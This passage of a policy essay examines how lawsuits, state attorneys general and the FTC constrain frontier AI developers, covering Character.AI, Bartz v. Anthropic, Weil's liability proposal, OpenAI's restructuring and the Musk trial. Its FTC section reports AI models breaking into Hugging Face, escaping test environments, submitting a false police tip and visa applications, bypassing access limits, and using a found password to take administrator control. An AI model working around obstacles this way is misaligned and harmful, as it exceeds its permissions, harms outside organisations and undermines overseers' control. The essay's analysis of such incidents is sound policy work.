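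But the companies also faced pressure from outside the courts. When Character.AI made by far its most drastic change, stopping teenagers from chatting freely, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. Two senators had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors the day before, and CNN notes that Senate Democrats had been looking into the company's safety practices. These pressures are hard to separate from the suits, since Garcia and Adam Raine's father had both testified to the Senate that September. The suits probably explain much of the speed of the changes and some of their content.

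OpenAI's October update is the most relevant to how developers build models, because the company changed the model's behavior rather than adding a separate control. By OpenAI's own measure, the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. A lawsuit probably helped bring about this safety improvement, but it has little bearing on whether a model can help with a cyberattack or escape its developer's control.

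### When the defendant runs out of money

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The costs seem to have been the bigger problem, because the company would have been losing money even without the lawsuits. From January to August it spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

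Character.AI is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, so the buyers are not supposed to inherit its liabilities (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs, an investment vehicle, has bid just over $32 million for the platform, and Disney has bid $20 million for a licence and some other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court will consider the sales on December 7 and 8. They would raise about $52 million, while Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. A family that has not yet settled may therefore have to compete with other creditors for whatever is left. A few dozen lawsuits were enough to raise doubts about whether the company can pay its victims, so a catastrophe would certainly raise such doubts about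 the company responsible.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest payment so far came from a copyright lawsuit against Anthropic. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company for using their books to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, a copyright doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and that Anthropic could also buy printed books and scan them. But he ruled that it had no right to download millions of books from pirate websites and keep them in a permanent library.

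The second part exposed Anthropic to very large damages under copyright law. A jury can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work that a company willfully infringes, without proof of what the author lost. The case came to cover about 482,000 books, so the possible damages ranged from roughly $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum.

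Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reported that a judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement on July 20, 2026, and rejected objections that it was too small. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported that authors and publishers get about $3,000 per book and had filed claims for about 91% of the books.

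When Anthropic settled, its annualized revenue (monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) was just over $5 billion, so the payment equaled about three and a half months of revenue. It had also just raised $13 billion from investors. By February 2026 its annualized revenue was $14 billion, and the same payment would have equaled less than six weeks of revenue. The payment has almost certainly become easier to afford since then.

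The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not to withdraw or retrain any model. It covers only past conduct, so authors can still sue over later piracy or over Claude's output. Its main effect on other developers is probably to make them buy books rather than pirate them.

Fear of liability affected Anthropic before anyone sued. According to Alsup's ruling, the company became less keen on training with pirated books for legal reasons, and in early 2024 it hired a former Google executive to find another way to get books. It then spent millions of dollars on printed books, which it cut up and scanned. This is good evidence that the law changed a developer's decision about training, although Anthropic kept the pirated copies.

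The copyright case worked better than the death cases because the harm was much easier to prove, which has little to do with how serious a harm is. Each download was a separate violation with damages set by law, whereas the Raines have to show what caused their son's death.

Even this constraint may not last. According to Bot Mutiny, dozens of other copyright cases continue, and in one the Justice Department has told the court that training on copyrighted works is lawful and essential for national security and "global dominance". The federal government is therefore using the race argument to help a developer avoid liability.

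### Could lawsuits prevent a catastrophe?

A lawsuit can't take more from a company than the company has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is considering a release that might cause $10 trillion in damage. It has no more financial reason to prevent that than to prevent $100 billion in damage, because liability for either would bankrupt it. If the disaster kills enough people, there may also be no court left to hear a case.

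Harm from a model can also be hard to trace. The Raines found their son's conversations on his phone, but someone who used a model to design a virus would try to leave no such record. Even if plaintiffs had a record, the developer could blame the criminal. OpenAI is already making a version of this argument in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, saying that it could not have known about the attack in advance and had no obligation to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the courts accept that argument, plaintiffs will find it hard to hold developers liable for helping terrorists.

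Some harms, such as the damage to critical thinking that the eight states allege, are also spread so thinly that no individual has much reason to sue. Attorneys general can bring some of these cases instead.

Finally, an AI system might cause harm before release. Product liability is a poor fit for a model the company has never sold, though a victim could still sue for negligence. Bonta takes a more promising approach in his suit over the Hugging Face breach, asking a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models before they do anything worse.

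### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has the best-known plan for fixing these problems. Most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate, so his paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that suggest a disaster could have happened.

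As a simplified example, suppose that a flaw in a released model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, which nobody could pay for, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident that leads to a lawsuit. The expected cost of the larger damage is $1 billion. For the developer to bear that full cost in expectation, a court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages after the minor accident, since $10 billion × 1/10 = $1 billion. A developer that anticipated this would be willing to spend up to $1 billion to remove the risk before release.

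Weil would combine this with strict liability, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Strict liability already applies to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* Weil argues that developing frontier AI is similar. Developers would also have to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). The insurance matters because many companies could not pay $10 billion, and because an insurer would want to inspect a developer before covering it.

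The most obvious objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. If the chance of disaster in the example were instead 1 in 1,000,000, the right award would be $100 million, and experts' estimates of AI risk differ by much more than that change in probability. Existing law is also an obstacle, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. A $10 million accident could therefore normally support less than $100 million in punitive damages. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the law greatly limits such awards.

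Weil concedes that liability could also give developers "strong incentives to eliminate warning shots", meaning minor accidents, while doing little to prevent a disaster. Weil's proposal would therefore allow punitive damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the accident would also have reduced the risk of disaster. That is sensible in principle, but a jury would have to work out which precautions meet that test.

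Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. Weil is right that a regulator can miss dangers that a developer knows about. But a regulator can stop a release, which matters a great deal when the harm would be irreversible.

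The Hugging Face breach is the kind of near miss that Weil has in mind. Hugging Face's losses were probably trivial beside OpenAI's revenue, so ordinary compensation would barely affect OpenAI. Under Weil's proposal, a court would also estimate how likely the same failure was to cause a disaster, and increase the damages to reflect that risk. OpenAI's experts would presumably say the chance was close to zero, but a court that awarded only Hugging Face's losses would leave the risk out of the damages altogether.

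Large penalties for near misses, however, would give developers a reason to hide them. OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach within days. If that admission could have cost it billions of dollars, its lawyers might well have advised it to say nothing. Weil's proposal would therefore need to come with a duty to report such incidents, and California's existing reporting duty did not cover this breach.

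## OpenAI's restructuring, the attorneys general and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI began as a charity, which gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California power over its structure that they don't have over its main rivals. In 2025 they used that power to keep the company under its nonprofit parent, and then approved a new structure on conditions. One condition is that a safety committee keeps the power to halt a model's release. Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued to reverse its shift toward profit but lost in May 2026 because he had filed too late.

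### Why Delaware and California had a say

A charity has no shareholders, and the people it is supposed to help usually can't sue if its directors misuse its money. State law makes the attorney general responsible for doing so. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can, benefits all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of its nonprofits, which in this case means "all of humanity".

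California's power comes from a law on charitable trusts. The law also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, according to the agreement the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI.

Charity law protects a charity's purpose, so it is relevant to AI safety only because OpenAI made safe development part of its purpose. The two states could not have used charity law against Google or Meta.

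### The structure before 2025

In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. The nonprofit stayed in control, and the company said the subsidiary would put the mission ahead of investors' returns. Those returns were capped, and the nonprofit was entitled to anything above the cap.

The caps were very high. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's case, puts the subsidiary's overall cap at more than $250 billion. Investors had to receive that amount before the nonprofit shared in the rest. Microsoft could get up to $20 billion for the $1 billion it invested in 2019, and up to $60 billion for the $10 billion it agreed to invest in 2023. The $60 billion limit grew by 20% a year from January 2025, so it would have doubled in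 less than four years.

For safety, the nonprofit's control mattered more than the profit caps, because its board had the legal power to overrule management and fire the chief executive. The board fired Altman in November 2023, but gave way to pressure from investors and staff, almost all of whom threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him lost their seats.

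In February 2022 Altman shared with Microsoft a plan that would have removed the nonprofit from formal control. In December 2024 OpenAI publicly proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit would have received shares and spent its wealth on charitable work, but it would no longer have overseen the business.

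Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October, when news of the restructuring idea first came out. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI gave up the main part of the plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The company said it made the decision after talking to civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Jennings's office attributes the decision to its own and California's "engagement and prompting." These similar explanations are good evidence that the states constrained OpenAI.

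Musk's lawsuit may have added to the pressure. That March, the judge had strongly indicated she would be inclined to block the conversion if Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2025).

### The conditions of October 2025

The final plan still created a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth some $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) reported that Microsoft got 27% and that the foundation planned to give $25 billion toward health and AI safety.

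The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole power to appoint directors, rather than through its 26% stake. Neither state's published conditions fix the size of that stake, though California's agreement relies on the deal being financially fair to the nonprofit.

| Subject | Condition | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Either attorney general |
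| Safety decisions | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | The foundation, by removing directors; either attorney general |
| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the foundation and can require precautions, including halting a release | Either attorney general, if OpenAI takes the power away |
| Notice | California gets 21 days' warning before the foundation consents to a change of control or mission; Delaware gets advance notice of significant governance changes | The state that did not get its notice |
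| Information | The company reports publicly every year on its mission, and its senior staff are available to meet California officials every quarter | California's attorney general |

California's conditions are easier to enforce than Delaware's. They are in a signed agreement, which names the San Francisco Superior Court for disputes and ends only if both sides consent in writing. It sets no fines, so the state would have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. Delaware's announcement mentions neither a court nor a penalty, and Jennings would presumably have to rely on her general power to sue on behalf of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. California's agreement applies only to the state and OpenAI, so an employee or customer who noticed a breach could report it but probably couldn't sue under it.

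The committee's formal powers look strong. It can halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, and California's agreement gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board and can attend the company's board meetings, but is not a director of the company.

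However, the committee doesn't have to use the right to stop a model that the states secured for it. If it approved a dangerous release after a careless review, OpenAI would still have met this condition. An attorney general could argue that the directors had breached their duty to the mission, but that would be harder to prove than a failure to give notice, and a court would probably hear the case after the release.

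The rule on safety decisions leaves a gap too, because neither document defines a safety issue. Whether to release a model that could help someone build a weapon is clearly a safety issue. But the company could treat its budget for safety research, or the speed at which it trains larger models, as a business matter and take shareholders' interests into account.

The right to notice is also weaker than a veto. If the foundation's board decided to give up its Class N shares, and with them its control of the company, California would have three weeks to investigate, using experts OpenAI would pay for. It would then have to find legal grounds to object.

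### Did the states use these powers in 2026?

Neither office is publicly known to have invoked the restructuring conditions after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that July.

In September 2025, while the restructuring was still under review, both attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about chatbots and suicide. They warned that "before we get to benefiting" humanity, OpenAI needed safety measures good enough to avoid harm (quoted in Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025). They also promised that safe deployment would be "required and enforced by our respective offices" (quoted by MLex).

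California sued OpenAI over the breach. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). But he relied on general laws that he could have used against any company. Jennings is not known to have sued over the breach. Iowa's attorney general led a letter from 16 states telling OpenAI to preserve its records, but Forkast's list of those states includes neither Delaware nor California.

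Bonta may have had good reason to choose other laws, because the breach happened during internal testing, whereas the committee's most specific power is over releases. Still, the 2025 agreement could have helped with the state's complaint that OpenAI disclosed little in response to its subpoena, because OpenAI had agreed to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations" before their regular meetings. Officials may have raised the breach at one of those meetings, which are private.

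It is also unclear whether the committee played any part in OpenAI's decisions that summer to pause some training and slow the release of GPT-6 Astra, and there is no public evidence that it did. If it did, the conditions helped protect a body that changed what a frontier developer trained and when it released a model, which would be an important success for the states.

### Musk's claims and his right to sue

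Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in February 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. He sued in a California state court in February 2024 and in federal court that August. His main claim was that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had breached a charitable trust, an obligation to use donated money for the purpose it was given for. Musk said he had donated on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. He also accused the defendants of fraud and unjust enrichment, and Microsoft of helping them.

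Musk first had to show that he had standing, the right to bring the case. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, the state's supreme court allowed other people with a special interest in a trust to sue as well. OpenAI argued that a donor had no such interest, and that Musk had in any case lost any legal claim over the money by giving it through intermediaries. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in her January 2026 order. She reasoned that excluding everyone who gives through an intermediary would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

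Donors can therefore sometimes sue when an attorney general won't, which mattered here because California had declined to join Musk's suit. But this option is limited, because most frontier developers have investors rather than donors, and because it requires a donor with the money and motive to sue. OpenAI said Musk's motive was to take control of it, and in April 2026 it asked both attorneys general to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

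Gonzalez Rogers had refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring before trial. She called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" (quoted in Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*), but offered to speed up the trial because of the public interest at stake. By the time the trial began, OpenAI had completed its restructuring with the states' approval.

### The 2026 trial

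Musk dropped the fraud claims days before the trial, Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*. That left his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

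The case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue over the alleged breach of trust, so he would be too late if he had known, or should have known, about it before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that it had announced its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Altman had sent Musk a draft of the terms in August 2018. According to the Daily Journal, Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps.

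On May 18, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Musk had waited too long to sue. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The claim against Microsoft failed as a result. The Decoder reported that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, and no ruling on an appeal is known.

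A win for Musk could have forced OpenAI to change its leadership and structure, a far greater effect than any fine under California's SB 53. But the court was not judging whether OpenAI's models were safe. When Musk's lawyer asked what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, Gonzalez Rogers said existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. Returning OpenAI to a purely charitable structure might have made it more cautious, or might have driven its staff and investors to a competitor, as nearly happened in 2023.

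### What the case made public

The most revealing documents were Brockman's private notes from 2017, when OpenAI's founders were arguing about whether to seek profits. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" he wrote that September. In November, after he and Altman had told Musk they wanted to keep the nonprofit, he wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". The notes suggest that the nonprofit structure was a poor safeguard if it depended on the founders' commitment to it, though he wrote them privately during a bitter dispute and they don't prove that anyone broke the law.

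People at Microsoft had doubts too. In 2018 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open project so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

The case also reflected badly on Musk. He had once proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow", and he admitted at the trial that xAI had partly used OpenAI's models to train its own.

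The public learned much more about why OpenAI changed its structure from discovery in Musk's lawsuit than from any of the company's disclosures. The best-known evidence was about money and control, and mostly dated from years before ChatGPT. The public can learn little from it about how OpenAI now decides whether a model is safe to release.

### Did the states win control over safety?

Supporters of the settlement compare it with OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, which would have made the nonprofit a rich charity with no authority over the models. By that comparison the states did well, because under the final plan the nonprofit can replace the company's directors and its committee can stop a release. Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, praised the settlement for keeping a nonprofit in control while giving OpenAI "the flexibility it needs to compete" (Office of Senator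 Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

Critics compare the settlement with the structure it replaced. In April 2025 a coalition called Not For Private Gain, which included former OpenAI employees, published a letter asking both attorneys general to stop the restructuring, arguing that OpenAI would give up safeguards such as nonprofit control and the limits on investors' profits. Twelve former employees told the court in Musk's case that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. OpenAI's retreat in May answered the critics' main objection, but not all of them. The old subsidiary had promised to put the mission ahead of returns in general, whereas the new company must ignore returns only when deciding safety and security issues.

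The restructuring also removed the profit caps. In a simplified case where investors' profits stopped at $250 billion and the nonprofit received everything above that, the nonprofit would have done better than with a 26% share once total profits passed about $340 billion. The real caps were higher and rising, so the actual threshold would be higher too. But OpenAI was already worth $852 billion in May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Without a cap, investors also have more to gain from every additional release, the pressure the original structure was meant to limit.

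Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, which had urged the attorneys general to reject an earlier version of the deal, went further and called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. That overlooks the board's firing of Altman, although his return within days rather supports Weissman's point. The old safeguard was formally stronger than the new one, but it failed the only time the board seriously used it.

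The critics are probably right that the states approved a weaker structure, but the practical loss was smaller than it looks. The states missed a bigger opportunity to make the foundation's board independent of the company. The conditions require only two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, so all the others can oversee a company they also help to run. Those directors must take a yearly course on keeping the two roles separate, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps to teach.

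## The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

Delaware and California had power over OpenAI because it began as a charity. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, has authority over most American companies, including every frontier developer. In the summer of 2026 it began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over the safety of their products, and in October it demanded documents and testimony. It is not known to have charged any of them, so the investigation has not yet imposed a safety duty on anyone.

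### What counts as unfair or deceptive

The Commission's power comes mainly from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The ban does not mention AI or any other product, and each half has its own test:

- A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably, about something that matters to their choices. The Commission does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.
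- A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

The ban on deception can make a developer's safety promises enforceable. No federal statute requires a developer to test its models in a sealed environment, but if a developer falsely tells customers that it does, the Commission can treat the statement as deceptive. The Commission has used this approach for decades against companies that broke their privacy policies.

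On September 29, 2026, the leading AI companies signed a pledge at the White House to police their own development. Trump compared it to a constitution, though its rules were similar to what the companies were already doing, according to Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the Commission can enforce such commitments.

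That is probably right, though such enforcement, like SB 53, gives companies a reason to promise less. The Commission had the same power in 2023, when AI companies made their voluntary commitments to Biden, and it is not known to have enforced any of them.

### Subpoenas, orders and fines

The Commission usually investigates by sending a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that it can issue without a judge's approval. The demand can require documents, written answers and testimony under oath. A company that objects can ask the Commission to narrow or withdraw it. If the company still refuses, the Commission must ask a federal court to order compliance. The Commission keeps most of what it receives confidential, so the public may not see the evidence unless a case follows.

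If the Commission thinks a company has broken the law, it can bring a case before its own administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction. Most companies settle and accept an order, which typically lasts 20 years. These orders can require substantial changes to a company's work. In 2021 the Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial-recognition models it had built with photos from users it had misled. A similar order could make a frontier developer isolate its test environments and pay an outside assessor to check them.

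The Act generally allows fines only when a company breaks an existing order or a specific rule, because its general ban is so broad that a company may not know in advance what it forbids. A first violation of the ban therefore often leads to an order but no fine. The Commission can sometimes recover money for customers, but in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its quickest way of doing so.

A second violation can be very expensive. Facebook paid no fine when it settled privacy charges with the Commission in 2012, but in 2019 it paid $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for breaking the resulting order. A first order against an AI developer would create a similar threat, though Facebook's fine came seven years after its settlement, which is a very long time in AI.

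### Ferguson's record on AI

Andrew Ferguson, the Commission's chair, used to argue for leaving AI companies alone. In 2024, before he became chair, he dissented when the Commission acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, and that a developer should not be punished because others could misuse a general-purpose tool.

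In December 2025 the Commission, by then led by Ferguson, set aside the Rytr order, which had been final for about a year. The reversal matched White House instructions to reconsider the previous administration's cases, which suggests that a 20-year order may not survive a change of president.

Ferguson was more willing to question developers about children. In September 2025 the Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI, to explain how they tested the effects of companion chatbots on young users. It used its power to conduct studies, which it can use without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

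### The 2026 investigation

The Commission confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating AI companies over safety. Walker reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The breach therefore can't have prompted the investigation, though it probably influenced investigators' questions.

According to press reports summarized by Zweifel-Keegan, the Commission is interested in controls on AI agents, the handling of consumer data, and agents that got out of their test environments. The reports also name METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, as a subject of the investigation. The Act mostly covers businesses, so the Commission may want evidence from METR rather than a case against it. Even so, other outside evaluators may hesitate to work with developers if doing so exposes them to a federal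 investigation.

On October 14 the Commission sent civil investigative demands, each more than 50 pages long, to Anthropic and OpenAI. The demands covered marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. A spokesperson confirmed the demands, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The marketing materials may matter most, because to prove deception the Commission would have to compare what a company told its customers with what its records show.

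Twelve days later, the Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the Commission said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but that it did not name them.

In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. This is the clearest public sign that the Commission might affect how a frontier developer builds its models, but it is weak evidence that the Commission will. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in such filings because investors can sue over what they leave out. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that Anthropic's list of risks ran to about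 94 pages.

### What Anthropic disclosed in October

Five days before the subpoenas, Anthropic published a report on things Claude had done without permission during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
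- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic did not name the organizations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but the names of two soon became public.

On July 18, Anthropic gave a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the Philadelphia police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, nearly twelve weeks later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

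The other was the State Department. A model Anthropic was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and that an official said nobody had hacked its systems.

Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and the behavior as much less serious than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It attributed most cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The harm does seem to have been small, but the same behavior would be much more dangerous in a model that was better at getting around obstacles. Anthropic also apparently took weeks or months to notice what its models had done.

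The share filing later that month described worse incidents. During cybersecurity testing with an outside partner, someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Four models reached real computer systems outside it, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An early version of one model found a stored password, used it to take administrator control of another organization's system, and viewed someone's personal data, Almazora reports. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were trying to evade human oversight.

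### Did the investigation change anything?

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and said it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely. According to the filing, Anthropic also suspended some pre-release cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. On September 28, OpenAI announced that it was halting the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly in safety tests.

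A constraint would have to change decisions like these about training, testing and release. The companies made them while the Commission was investigating, and presumably knew that regulators would read about them. But neither company is known to have cited the Commission as a reason, and both had other good reasons. For example, a developer whose models keep submitting forms to government agencies would want to disconnect those models even without an investigation.

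The White House reacted to Anthropic's report more directly than the Commission did. On October 9, its Super Intelligence Force, a new AI task force that Ferguson co-chairs, said that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said. Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not specify penalties or how the government would enforce the requirement. The statement referred to a memorandum of understanding with the developers but cited no statute requiring them to report.

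The Commission might be able to fill part of that gap. If a company publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one, the Commission could argue that it had deceived its customers. It would still have to show that the promise mattered to them, and a first violation would probably bring no fine.

### Is the existing law enough?

Ferguson thinks it is too early for new laws on AI. At an event on September 25, he argued that the government should first find out whether consumer-protection and product-liability law are insufficient, and that it shouldn't listen only to established companies about how to regulate them. He has also accused AI firms of trying to frighten the public into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. He rejected the idea that companies can blame their AI agents, saying that if "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody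 asks what to do about the tool.

This argument is serious because Congress spent 2026 debating a federal law on frontier AI without passing one, while the Commission already had the power to question executives under oath. Ferguson's position is also more consistent with the Rytr dissent than it looks, because Rytr's customers might have misused its tool, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI were running their own agents in their own tests.

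But the dissent could make these cases difficult to win. Ferguson insisted on proof of substantial injury to consumers, and a spam tip did little harm to the police department that received it. The incidents matter mainly because they suggest that something much worse could happen, and Ferguson had been reluctant to act on such speculative harm. The Commission would probably do better by alleging deception and showing that a company's public claims about its testing were false. Bonta is already making a similar argument against OpenAI under California law.

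The Commission could use a deception case to punish a developer that lied about its precautions, but it would have a much weaker case against one that openly took very few. It also has no general power to review a model before release, though it could ask a court for an emergency injunction if it learned of a violation in time.

### Can the president choose the targets?

Congress designed the Commission to be independent. No more than three of its five commissioners can belong to the same party, and the FTC Act lets a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

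In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing either of misconduct. Slaughter sued. That September, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to let Trump keep her out of office while it considered whether to overturn the 1935 precedent. Because the ruling kept Slaughter out, the Commission's only two members were Republicans when it set aside the Rytr order three months later.

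Ferguson does not claim to be independent of the president. When Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya, Ferguson said he had no doubt about the president's constitutional authority to do so. He now leads the White House task force with Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo justified designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Ferguson is therefore investigating Anthropic while working closely with an official who has already tried to exclude it from government business.

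Anthropic told investors that it might be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" for its views on AI safety, according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). Some of the evidence supports this. The Commission has named only Anthropic as receiving demands for testimony, and it sent them on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors. Meta had also disclosed that its models escaped from a test, but it is not publicly known to have received a subpoena.

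In a precedent from outside AI, a federal judge in August 2025 blocked a Commission demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting on Elon Musk's social network, X.

The evidence that the Commission singled out Anthropic is still fairly weak. OpenAI received a subpoena of similar length on the same day, more demands are supposed to follow, and Anthropic's models did what the company reported. An impartial consumer-protection agency might well have opened the same investigation. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the Commission acted impartially, because its files are confidential and Trump has fired the two Democratic commissioners who might have dissented.

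Courts offer a company some protection at the end of the process, because the Commission has to prove a contested case and the company can appeal. They offer less protection at the start, when a demand for documents can cost the company money and worry its investors even if no one has proved it did anything wrong. Presidential control could also help a developer, because a president who wanted to protect it could press the Commission to drop its investigation, and the public might never learn what the subpoenas had turned up.

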